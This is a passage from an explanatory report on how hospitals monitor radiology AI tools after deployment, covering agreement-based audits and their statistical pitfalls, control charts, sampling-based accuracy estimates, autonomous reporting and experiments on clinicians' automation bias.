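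The thorough version uses a keyword search or language software to find every report that mentions a pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Staff match these reports to the AI's answers and review every conflict, ideally with adjudication by an expert radiologist. They then calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, and also the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged X-rays that really are clear:

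negative predictive value = true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives).

The silent phase yields one further measure, the enhanced detection rate, which estimates how many cases the AI could have added to those the radiologists found:

enhanced detection rate = extra true positives detected by the AI / all confirmed cases.

The protocol is inconsistent because it requires staff to settle conflicts by expert review but defines a false positive as a flag that the radiologist's report does not confirm. Under that definition, a real pneumothorax that the AI found and the radiologist missed counts as a false positive, even though the enhanced detection rate is meant to credit the AI for such cases.

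An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a silent-mode audit covers 2,000 X-rays, and the radiologists report a pneumothorax on 90 of them. The AI flags 80 of those 90 and another 30 that the radiologists called clear. Experts review the 40 conflicts and conclude that the radiologists were right about the 10 cases the AI missed and that 10 of the AI's 30 extra flags were correct.

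| | Scored against the original reports | Scored after expert review |
|---|---:|---:|
| True positives | 80 | 90 |
| False positives | 30 | 20 |
| False negatives | 10 | 10 |
| True negatives | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| Sensitivity | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 99.5% |

There are 100 confirmed cases, not counting any that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Of these, 10 were found only by the AI, so the enhanced detection rate is 10%. That rate is the maximum benefit from these cases, because in live use a radiologist might reject the AI's flag.

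Once the tool is live, the department repeats the audit and compares how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax with and without the AI. According to the guidance, checking only whether the agreement rate has drifted takes less work, because experts may not need to settle every conflict as long as the department counts agreement the same way each time.

A department that uses disagreement between radiologists and the AI to look for drift should compare one live period with another rather than use the silent period as its baseline. In silent mode, radiologists write their reports without seeing the AI's answer. Once the tool goes live, they see it and some will follow it, so disagreement will probably fall even if the tool is as accurate as before.

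The guidance also gives an example of a trigger. If disagreement on pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audit cycles, the department could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. These percentages are illustrative. They don't come from a study, and the Royal College of Radiologists doesn't propose them as a national threshold. With 100 cases per cycle, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, but with 1,000 cases per cycle, a rise from 30 to 80 would be hard to dismiss.

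### Pooling results between hospitals

A single hospital may see too few cases of a disease to notice a change quickly. The American College of Radiology addresses this with Assess-AI, a registry that monitors imaging AI across many American sites. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), participating organisations automatically submit data from certain types of AI tool. The College combines the data, sends each organisation its own results, and can spot wider trends sooner than any one organisation could.

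Pooling data across hospitals could help a hospital work out why its numbers have changed. If agreement with a clot-detection tool falls at one hospital but stays level at others using the same version, that hospital should look at its own scanners, patients and radiologists. If agreement falls at all of them in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause.

The data hospitals send limit what the registry can show. Under its technical specification, the registry collects final radiology reports, although Joyce and colleagues call the data outcome data. A hospital will therefore probably learn how often its tool agrees with its radiologists' reports and how that rate compares with rates elsewhere. A low rate could mean a bad tool, unusual patients or unusually good radiologists. If radiologists everywhere accept the same kind of false alarm, the pooled rate will still be high.

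The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. As Joyce and colleagues summarise it, a decline in a tool's performance is a patient safety event under the guidance, as are unsafe recommendations and near misses. This broader definition is useful because a hospital that adopts it would investigate a fall in accuracy before anyone had been harmed.

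The American College of Radiology also has ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, list it among numerous standards and frameworks that stress monitoring. They found that these often leave out practical details of how to monitor AI in a working department. They also cite a statement in which several international radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring and set yearly re-evaluation of each model as the minimum.

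### What radiologists say they do

Chow and colleagues approached 36 people with experience of AI or an interest in it, and interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants professionally, which may have made some more candid and others less so.

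Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, though many of their projects were still in early validation and had not reached routine use. The researchers had looked for radiologists with an interest in AI, so monitoring was probably even rarer among radiologists in general at the time.

The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiology reports by hand for a batch of past cases. At one site, radiologists entered a structured code with each chest X-ray report to make the comparison easier. Others saved interesting or mistaken cases to a folder or reported them through a form behind a QR code, and a local lead reviewed them later. Only one participant, in the United States, described using language software to extract diagnoses from reports and list conflicts for human review. Statistical methods for monitoring the tool's inputs or outputs were largely missing.

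Most of this experience came from testing before launch. Participants often described how they had evaluated a tool once and how they might monitor it later, so the study offers less evidence about ongoing monitoring than its title suggests.

Lack of time was the most common complaint. One participant had monitored a tool "voluntarily without getting paid for this work". Another had received no suggestions for monitoring from the supplier and had no way to send feedback. Rules on sharing patient data sometimes prevented the supplier from helping. Several participants doubted that language software could read ambiguous reports reliably, since its mistakes would mix with the AI's. One said that nobody had defined an adverse event for AI, a gap that the British definition of an adverse incident has since partly filled.

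The participants were also sceptical of the simplest way to record disagreement, an agree-or-disagree button on the screen. Only some radiologists press it, and they tend to press it more for errors than for normal cases, so counting the clicks would not give a reliable rate of disagreement. Another participant objected that hospitals buy AI to save radiologists work, and a compulsory click on every case adds to it.

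### Surveys, reviews and missing reports

Larger samples show similar results in less detail. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Becker and colleagues, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a 2024 national sample from the United States monitored AI after implementation, but most of those had no continuous way to detect drift. It also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, which it wrongly calls a majority.

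If both American percentages refer to the same hospitals, 41.9% did no monitoring and 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy, so most hospitals that monitored at all would have evaluated accuracy in some way. The percentages don't show how often they did so, or whether they used pathology, expert review or only the routine report. These choices largely determine whether a hospital would notice a decline in accuracy.

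Hospitals seem to put more effort into approving a tool than into monitoring it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments in the NHS. When the tools went live or began their pilots, data protection and procurement were relatively complete, but local validation, staff readiness, and the rules for monitoring and stopping the tools were less complete. The routes for escalating disagreements between clinicians and the AI were also unclear. Two deployments are a very small sample, and the researchers did not test whether different assessors would score them alike.

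Bryan Health, an American health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, also has more developed checks for proposed AI tools than for deployed ones. Five groups, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality, and data, each have a 12-question assessment for proposed tools. The health system is still developing its criteria for overseeing tools after deployment.

The white paper draws on an expert workshop in September 2025 and on calls with health systems, so it can't show how common any practice is. It concludes that no organisational procedures for keeping patients safe around clinical AI have become widespread. It also notes that ordinary incident reports may leave out the AI tool or blame something else. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually don't know that AI was used in their care, and clinicians don't always know either. The paper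 recommends that hospitals set safety thresholds before a tool goes live, decide what happens when the tool crosses one, and prepare a substitute workflow for when it is switched off.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing safety reporting system. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people accountable for the tool join the usual investigation. A separate database holds complaints that are not safety events, such as poor usability. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in the Duke programme they describe, do not report how many problems the system has found. The flag also depends on someone suspecting the AI.

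*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. The finding is hard to check because he doesn't give the review's title or say who wrote it.

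A hospital may monitor a tool even if its published papers don't mention it. A paper about a deployment usually covers the tool's accuracy and its effect on the work, and may leave out a monthly meeting to review errors because it seems routine. Reporting guidelines may also contribute to such omissions. Evans (2026) notes that these guidelines can end up serving as guidance on method where none exists. If a guideline doesn't cover oversight after launch, researchers who follow it have little reason to describe any.

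Some oversight exists outside the research literature. In an interview with the Australian trade publication Pulse+IT, a former chief medical officer of a national virtual care service described a feedback loop based on clinicians' disagreements with its AI triage system. She called it one of the service's most valuable governance mechanisms. The system sorted patients rather than diagnosing them, and she gave no measure of what the feedback caught. A review of published deployment studies could easily miss a scheme like this.

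Even a well-staffed hospital would have trouble finding out when to act on what it monitors. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers now need to work out which measurements should trigger action, and how to audit a tool when the true diagnoses arrive late or for only a few patients, rather than show that monitoring is desirable. The disagreement rate is the easiest measurement for hospitals to get, since every scan has a report.

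## What agreement between clinician and AI can and cannot show

A low rate of disagreement between radiologists and a tool is reassuring only if the radiologists are usually right and don't depend on the tool for their answers. Some monitoring proposals have assumed both. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (2020) defines monitoring as continuously checking that an algorithm performs as expected, "e.g., consistently with the radiologist". But agreement can hold steady while a tool gets worse, or fall while the tool's performance is unchanged. The earlier example of 10,000 scans, 1,500 of them with a lung clot, shows both.

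### Three changes to the 10,000 scans

The tool in that example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It found 1,350 clots, missed 150 and raised 425 false alarms, and its concordance with a perfect reader was 94.25%.

Suppose its sensitivity falls to 80%. It now misses 300 clots, twice as many as before, yet its concordance with the perfect reader falls only to 92.75%. As long as specificity stays the same,

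change in concordance = prevalence × change in sensitivity,

which here is 0.15 × 10 points, or 1.5 points. For a disease that 1% of patients have, the same doubling of misses would move concordance by a tenth of a point.

Real radiologists make mistakes and may rely on the tool. Suppose they begin to accept half of the worse tool's misses, perhaps because they now read unflagged scans more quickly. They still catch the other 150 and reject all 425 false alarms. The hospital's records then contain 150 misses and 575 disagreements, the same as before the decline, and concordance returns to 94.25%. If the hospital calculates sensitivity from the reports, it gets 1,200 / 1,350 = 88.9%, but the true figure is 80%. The tool and the radiologists have both missed clots in 150 patients, whom the records do not identify.

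The tool's decline lowers the share of scans on which radiologists diagnose a clot from 15% to 13.5%, and the share the tool flags from 17.8% to 16.3%. But a hospital would see almost the same pattern if the tool's performance had not changed and slightly fewer patients had clots.

Suppose instead that the tool and the perfect reader are the original ones, but prevalence falls to 5%, perhaps because doctors have started to order scans for lower-risk patients. The tool finds 450 of 500 clots and raises 475 false alarms on the 9,500 clot-free scans. Radiologists therefore reject 475 of its 925 flags, or 51%, up from 24%. Someone who watched only the rejection rate might conclude that the tool had broken down, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

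| | Original tool | Sensitivity falls, perfect reader | Sensitivity falls, radiologists accept half the misses | Prevalence falls to 5%, tool unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Sensitivity against the reports | 90% | 80% | 88.9% | 90% |
| Concordance with the reports | 94.25% | 92.75% | 94.25% | 94.75% |
| Share of AI flags rejected | 24% | 26% | 26% | 51% |
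| Clots missed by both | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A falling rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. The tool may have become more specific, more patients may have clots, or the radiologists may have stopped questioning its results.

A simple change to the calculation partly corrects the false sign of drift. If the hospital divides the rejected flags by the number of clot-free scans instead of the number of flags, it gets 5% at either prevalence. This works only while the radiologists' reports are accurate. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with two imperfect tests whose performance does not change. When prevalence falls from 23.2% to 7%, the share of the comparison test's positives that the new test also calls positive drops from 90.9% to 76.8%.

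FDA wrote this guidance for manufacturers seeking permission to sell a test, but the arithmetic is the same for a hospital. The guidance recommends using "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with a reference standard, and uses "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for all other comparisons. A hospital that reported the 88.9% in the example above as positive percent agreement would at least be labeling the figure correctly.

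### How errors drop out of the comparison

The 150 hidden misses came from radiologists who followed the tool. The general problem is that the tool has influenced the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two forms of this problem. In diagnostic review bias, a reader who knows the test result looks harder for disease when the test was positive. In incorporation bias, the test result forms part of the evidence for the final diagnosis, which often happens when the reference standard is a clinician's judgement. A report that a radiologist writes with an orange alert on the screen is open to both biases. Incorporation bias makes a test look more accurate than it is, so the FDA advises against comparing a test with any procedure that uses the test's own result.

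A radiologist who never sees the tool's output can still make the same mistakes as the tool, because some clots are hard for everyone to find. *Retrospective batch analysis*, the study of 3,316 scans described earlier, gives some evidence of this. Its radiologists worked without AI support, so the tool could not have influenced their reports. They missed 60 clots, including 46 in the subsegmental arteries, which are the smallest that radiologists usually assess. The AI missed 23 clots, including 16 in these arteries.

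The number of clots that both the AI and the radiologists missed can only be estimated. The AI missed about 3.5% of the clots that the radiologists found. If it missed the same share of those that they overlooked, only about two more patients would have had a clot that nobody detected. This estimate assumes that the AI and the radiologists err independently, and the concentration of missed clots in small arteries is a reason to doubt that. If 1% of the 2,588 scans that both called negative did contain a clot, there would be 26 more clots, and the AI's sensitivity would be 93.4% rather than the 96.8% that the study reports.

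The researchers could not tell which of these is closer, because they adjudicated only the 95 cases where the AI and the radiologists disagreed. They point out in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* that a clot both missed would not change the comparison between the two. That is a fair defence of their study, since they were asking whether the AI or the radiologists missed more. But it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how accurate its tool is this year, and whether it was more accurate last year.

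FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and illustrates it with an example of 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect comparison test disagree on nine of them. Someone settles those nine with a reference standard, assumes the other 211 results are right, and corrects the table. The corrected table gives the new test a sensitivity of 45 / 46, or 97.8%. Its true sensitivity is 44 / 51, or 86.3%, because both tests were negative for six sick patients, who were never retested. Agreement also rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. Because the corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, settling the nine cases by tossing a coin would also have raised it.

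In the 10,000 scans, a flawless expert panel could review all 575 disagreements and the tool's measured sensitivity would still be 88.9%.

Statisticians have known this for decades, and the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that they typically advise against the practice. Laboratory researchers sometimes follow the advice. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the researchers ran a third test on 86 conflicting results but did not reclassify any of them, because they had not retested the results that agreed. Evaluations of diagnostic AI are often less strict. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study in NHS Wales, pathologists reported every case before the AI ran, which was a sound first step. But the researchers then accepted the original diagnosis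 wherever the AI agreed with it, and sent only the conflicts for a second review.

### Why kappa does not solve this

Researchers who report agreement often add Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. Its formula is

κ = (observed concordance − chance concordance) / (1 − chance concordance).

Chance concordance is the share of scans on which the tool and the radiologists would agree if each kept their usual rate of positives but assigned them at random. The original tool flags 17.75% of scans and radiologists report a clot on 15%, so chance concordance is 0.1775 × 0.15 + 0.8225 × 0.85, or about 0.726. Kappa is then (0.9425 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726), or 0.79.

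The bottom row of the table gives kappa for the other cases, where it is a poor guide to whether the tool has declined. The lowest value, 0.61, is for the hospital whose tool has not changed. Clots are so rare there that almost every answer is negative, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 0.87, and the same error rates produce a much lower kappa. Where the tool has declined and radiologists accept half of its misses, kappa is 0.77, only slightly below its starting value.

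Kappa corrects for the agreement that two independent readers would reach by chance. When a radiologist signs "no clot" because the tool raised no flag, the match isn't due to chance, so it counts as real agreement in kappa.

### How many scans it takes to notice a decline

Even if the hospital learned the true diagnosis for every patient, it would still have to distinguish a real decline from chance variation.

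If a hospital performs 200 of these scans a week and 15% of the patients have clots, its weekly estimate of sensitivity is based on only 30 patients. The standard error of that estimate, which describes how far it typically falls from the true value by chance, is √[s(1 − s) / n], where s is the sensitivity and n is the number of patients with clots. For a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points after one week and 2.7 points after four weeks, when n has reached 120.

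So one week's figure is nearly useless. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses three clots in an average week, but six or more in about one week in 14. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses six in an average week, but three or fewer in about one week in eight.

For rarer diseases the wait is much longer. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a sample of 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department, of which four showed a pneumothorax. The AI found three of the four, a sensitivity of 75% with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%. Its negative predictive value was 99.7%, but a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 98.8%. At that prevalence, a hospital taking 200 X-rays a week would need a year to collect 120 cases. In all but the largest departments, this shortage of cases would limit the pneumothorax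 audit that the Royal College of Radiologists suggests.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Manufacturers have long faced a similar problem in detecting when a machine has started to produce more defects than usual. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the charts manufacturers use.

A Shewhart control chart plots each new value against limits set a fixed number of standard deviations, usually three, above and below the normal average. For the clot tool, the normal average is three misses a week and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the upper limit is 7.9 and eight or more misses in a week set off the alarm. If the tool's sensitivity is still 90%, this happens about once in 128 weeks. If the sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it happens about once in four weeks. These average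 waiting times are usually called the in-control and out-of-control average run lengths (*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, 2025).

The chart judges each week by itself, so a run of weeks that are all a little worse than normal never triggers it. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. Each week the hospital calculates

S(this week) = max[0, S(last week) + misses − normal average − k].

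The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half the shift the hospital wants to detect. Here that shift is from three misses to six, so k is 1.5. Each week, the hospital adds that week's misses minus 4.5 to the sum, which can't go below zero. An alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold h. In the following run, the tool's sensitivity drops to 80% at the start of week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
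|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misses | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

No week has eight misses, so the Shewhart chart never signals. With h set to 5, the CUSUM chart signals in week 8.

With h at 3, it would do so in week 6. But a tool that was working normally and happened to miss six clots one week and seven the next would also set it off. With any such chart, changing the threshold to reduce false alarms also increases delay. *KAISEN* (2026) reports that, in tests on clinical risk models with simulated shifts, doubling a CUSUM threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but roughly doubled the average delay. The right balance depends on the harm each error does. A false alarm leads to a few days of expert review or the suspension of a working tool. Each week of delay at 80% sensitivity means three more missed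 clots, minus those that the radiologists catch.

Both charts depend on the true number of misses. If the hospital counts only the misses that radiologists correct, and radiologists have begun to accept half of the AI's misses, the count averages three a week both before and after the decline. The charts would then signal no more often than they do by chance, however long the hospital waited.

### The case for formal hypothesis tests

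Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should go further and treat monitoring as a set of statistical tests with known error rates. They describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, and worry that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline in the AI's performance.

In their central test, the hospital first chooses the largest drop in performance, τ, that it will tolerate on clinical grounds. The null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than τ since deployment. The hospital concludes that it has fallen by more only if the data would be improbable under that hypothesis. A variant compares current performance with a fixed minimum instead of performance at deployment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) similarly defines degradation as a fall of more than a set margin below the validation result, to which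 the formal test adds an allowance for chance.

If a hospital's baseline sensitivity is 90% and it tolerates a drop of five points, a measured sensitivity of 82% is three points beyond the margin. If that measurement comes from 120 patients over four weeks, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the result falls well short of significance at the usual 5% level. Over 16 weeks, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the same result would just reach significance.

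This approach probably helps most by making a hospital decide beforehand how large a decline matters and how often it will tolerate a false alarm. Few hospitals seem to have written down either. The approach also prevents the argument after every bad month about whether the numbers mean anything.

Dolin and colleagues should have examined their choice of null hypothesis more closely. They presume that the tool is fine until the data prove otherwise, so a hospital with few patients will almost always conclude that nothing is wrong. Failing to find a decline doesn't demonstrate sustained performance, although they present the test as a way to do so. For a safety check, a hospital could instead presume that the tool has declined by more than τ, and keep using it without extra safeguards only while the data contradict this. A small hospital would then have to acknowledge that it doesn't know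 whether the tool has declined that much.

Repeated testing is a further problem because a weekly test at the 5% level can raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks, and more often if the hospital also tests each scanner and patient group. Dolin and colleagues point to procedures that control the error rate across many tests. They class control charts as heuristics, though the charts were designed for checking the same process repeatedly.

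The larger obstacle is obtaining true diagnoses, which the paper describes as an open problem. It suggests having experts label the most informative cases, or using substitutes such as billing codes, but warns that substitutes add noise and may themselves degrade. A radiologist's report is also a substitute. If the tool has influenced the report, the test can have perfectly controlled error rates and still measure agreement rather than diagnostic accuracy.

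### Better evidence and what it costs

The most direct way to remove the tool's influence is for the radiologist to record a diagnosis before seeing the output. The software can withhold the alert until the radiologist enters a provisional diagnosis, then keep both answers. This adds a little time to each scan and sacrifices speed, which is most of a triage tool's benefit. A scan's position in the queue also reveals the AI's result. A hospital could limit the practice to a random share of scans, or ask other radiologists to read recent cases without the AI output. *RAISE* (2023), a framework for the safe use of AI in radiology, treats comparison with clinicians' diagnoses as one signal of drift, and blinded expert readings of recent cases as the gold standard for measuring it. Blinded readers can still miss clots that are hard for everyone to detect.

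To find those, somebody has to look again at some of the scans on which the tool and the report agree. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show how to estimate sensitivity from a sample. They sort the cases into the four combinations of test and comparison result, apply the reference standard to a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of each group. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, 800 reference tests produce a sensitivity estimate of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 90% from simple comparison with the imperfect standard. Without the sorting, the same precision would take about 1,450 reference tests.

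Of the 10,000 scans, the tool and the radiologists both called 8,225 negative, but 150 of these (1.8%) contain a clot. If experts reread a random 500 of the 8,225, they would find about nine of these missed clots. Scaling that result up to all 8,225 and combining it with a review of the 575 disagreements gives an estimated sensitivity for the tool of about 80%, with a range of roughly 75% to 85%, which clearly excludes the apparent 88.9%.

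At ten minutes a scan, 500 readings take one specialist about two working weeks. The method is also slow, because at 200 scans a week the 10,000 scans take 50 weeks to accumulate, which leaves ten to reread each week. After the first month, the experts would have read 40 scans and most likely found one clot or none. Random review of agreed cases is therefore better for correcting the accuracy estimate once or twice a year than for detecting problems quickly. A hospital can speed it up by sampling more heavily from scans where the tool's output was uncertain, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

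Patient outcomes are another check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. Some patients whose clots went unnoticed will come back with worse symptoms, and a hospital that links its records can count them. However, the hospital has to wait for those patients to return, and the count leaves out those who recover or go elsewhere.

Treatment can also make an accurate tool look inaccurate, because it changes outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes software that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Clinicians who trust it arrange early follow-up for the patients it marks as high-risk. If the follow-up keeps those patients well, correct predictions look like false alarms. The paper shows that a hospital has to adjust for the treatment each patient received before it can estimate accuracy.

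One way around this is to withhold the tool's output for some patients, so that it cannot affect their care. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes this for risk scores that developers retrain on new data. The group should be large enough to give reliable results but no larger, because its members forgo any benefit from the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that better predictions for future patients may not justify withholding the score, particularly without informed consent. The objection would be stronger still for a tool that finds lung clots, because a patient could die from a missed clot. It is somewhat weaker when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps.

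Fixed test sets are much cheaper. The hospital collects a few hundred scans, has experts establish the diagnoses once, and runs the tool on them after every update. Because the scans stay the same, any change in the results must come from the software, but the test set can't reveal a change in patients or scanners. In the earlier breast-screening example, a test set of older mammograms would have given the same results before and after the mammography update that tripled the AI's recall rate. A fixed set is useful beside live monitoring because if live accuracy falls but the test results don't change, the software is probably not the cause.

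### When no clinician reads the scan

All of this assumes that a radiologist reads every scan. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider tools that would issue a normal report on their own and pass only the remaining X-rays to a radiologist. British law currently forbids this because a human operator must sign each report. The company Oxipit already has a CE mark, which is required for sale in Europe, for a tool that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality.

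Radiologists would still read the X-rays that the tool flags, so the hospital could continue to count false alarms. But they would not read the ones it calls normal, so the hospital could no longer find missed abnormalities by auditing discrepancies between the tool and the radiologist. Nash and colleagues doubt that adverse event reports could make up for this, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the tool calls normal.

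The size of that selection depends on how common disease is. In studies that Nash and colleagues cite, such tools had a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28% to 67%. Suppose that a tool with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50% reads 10,000 X-rays, of which 10% are abnormal. It calls 4,510 normal, including ten that are abnormal. If its sensitivity falls to 95%, it misses 50 abnormal X-rays instead of ten. A random sample of 500 X-rays that the tool called normal would contain about one missed abnormality before the decline and five or six after it. A hospital that raised the alarm at four or more would detect the decline about 80% of the time, with a false alarm in about 3% of audits when nothing had changed.

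Radiologists can manage that and still avoid most of the work the tool was meant to save them. But *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the prevalence of abnormalities on chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. At 1%, the same check would need a sample about ten times as large, which is more X-rays than the tool would classify as normal in the whole batch of 10,000. Screening programmes with few abnormal X-rays have the most to gain from autonomous reporting, but they would also need the longest time to check the tool.

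A random sample does have an advantage over the routine audits it would replace, because radiologists can read it independently. If the hospital mixes the selected X-rays into the ordinary reading list, the radiologist doesn't know that the AI has called them normal. Nash and colleagues also want radiologists and trainees to keep seeing some normal X-rays, so that they don't lose their sense of what normal looks like, and the same readings could serve both purposes. The hospital would first have to settle what counts as normal. Studies differ on whether harmless chronic changes qualify, and if radiologists used a different definition from the tool's, some disagreements would have nothing to do with drift.

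## Experiments on whether clinicians reject wrong AI advice

The earlier example, in which a clot tool's decline did not show up in the hospital's records, assumed that radiologists accepted half of the tool's misses. Researchers measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice by giving them cases whose diagnosis the researchers already know, along with an AI output that is sometimes wrong, either because the AI made a mistake or because the researchers inserted one.

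### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested clinicians in 13 US states. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and they worked through vignettes, which are short written cases. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure and gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two vignettes without AI, to set a baseline, and then saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

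| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% |
| Standard model, with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% |
| Biased model, with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, while the standard model raised it by about three. At those rates, a tool that gave biased predictions for more than a fifth of patients would make clinicians less accurate overall than having no tool. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations recovered only two of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many had no particular reason to look for bias.

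The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

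Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

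Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received wrong advice on only three of the six vignettes, so if those three account for the whole difference, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger, because only about 70% consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

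The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The vignettes on respiratory failure show that it is, since accuracy fell below the clinicians' own baseline. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that showed the same.

A warning beside the advice may help. In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a similar trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, using ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received wrong recommendations for three of six vignettes. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each vignette, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

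It isn't clear that these physicians thought harder. A red light means three other models flagged the answer as doubtful, so it gives the doctor a second opinion as well as a prompt to be careful. In a hospital, the light would fail whenever the other models made the same error as the first.

### When the advice is right and clinicians discount it

Agarwal and colleagues, at MIT and Harvard, found radiologists who gave AI too little weight, whereas the experiments above all look for clinicians who trust it too much. Digital Health Insights' *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (2023) reports that an early version of the study had 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam diagnose chest X-rays. They saw the image alone or with an AI prediction, clinical notes, or both. The AI was CheXpert, which had outperformed two out of three radiologists in earlier tests, and the participants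 knew that it was accurate.

Clinical notes made the radiologists almost 5% more accurate. The AI predictions made no difference on average, even though a radiologist would often have been more accurate by simply copying them. The radiologists sometimes discounted a prediction when it conflicted with their own conclusion.

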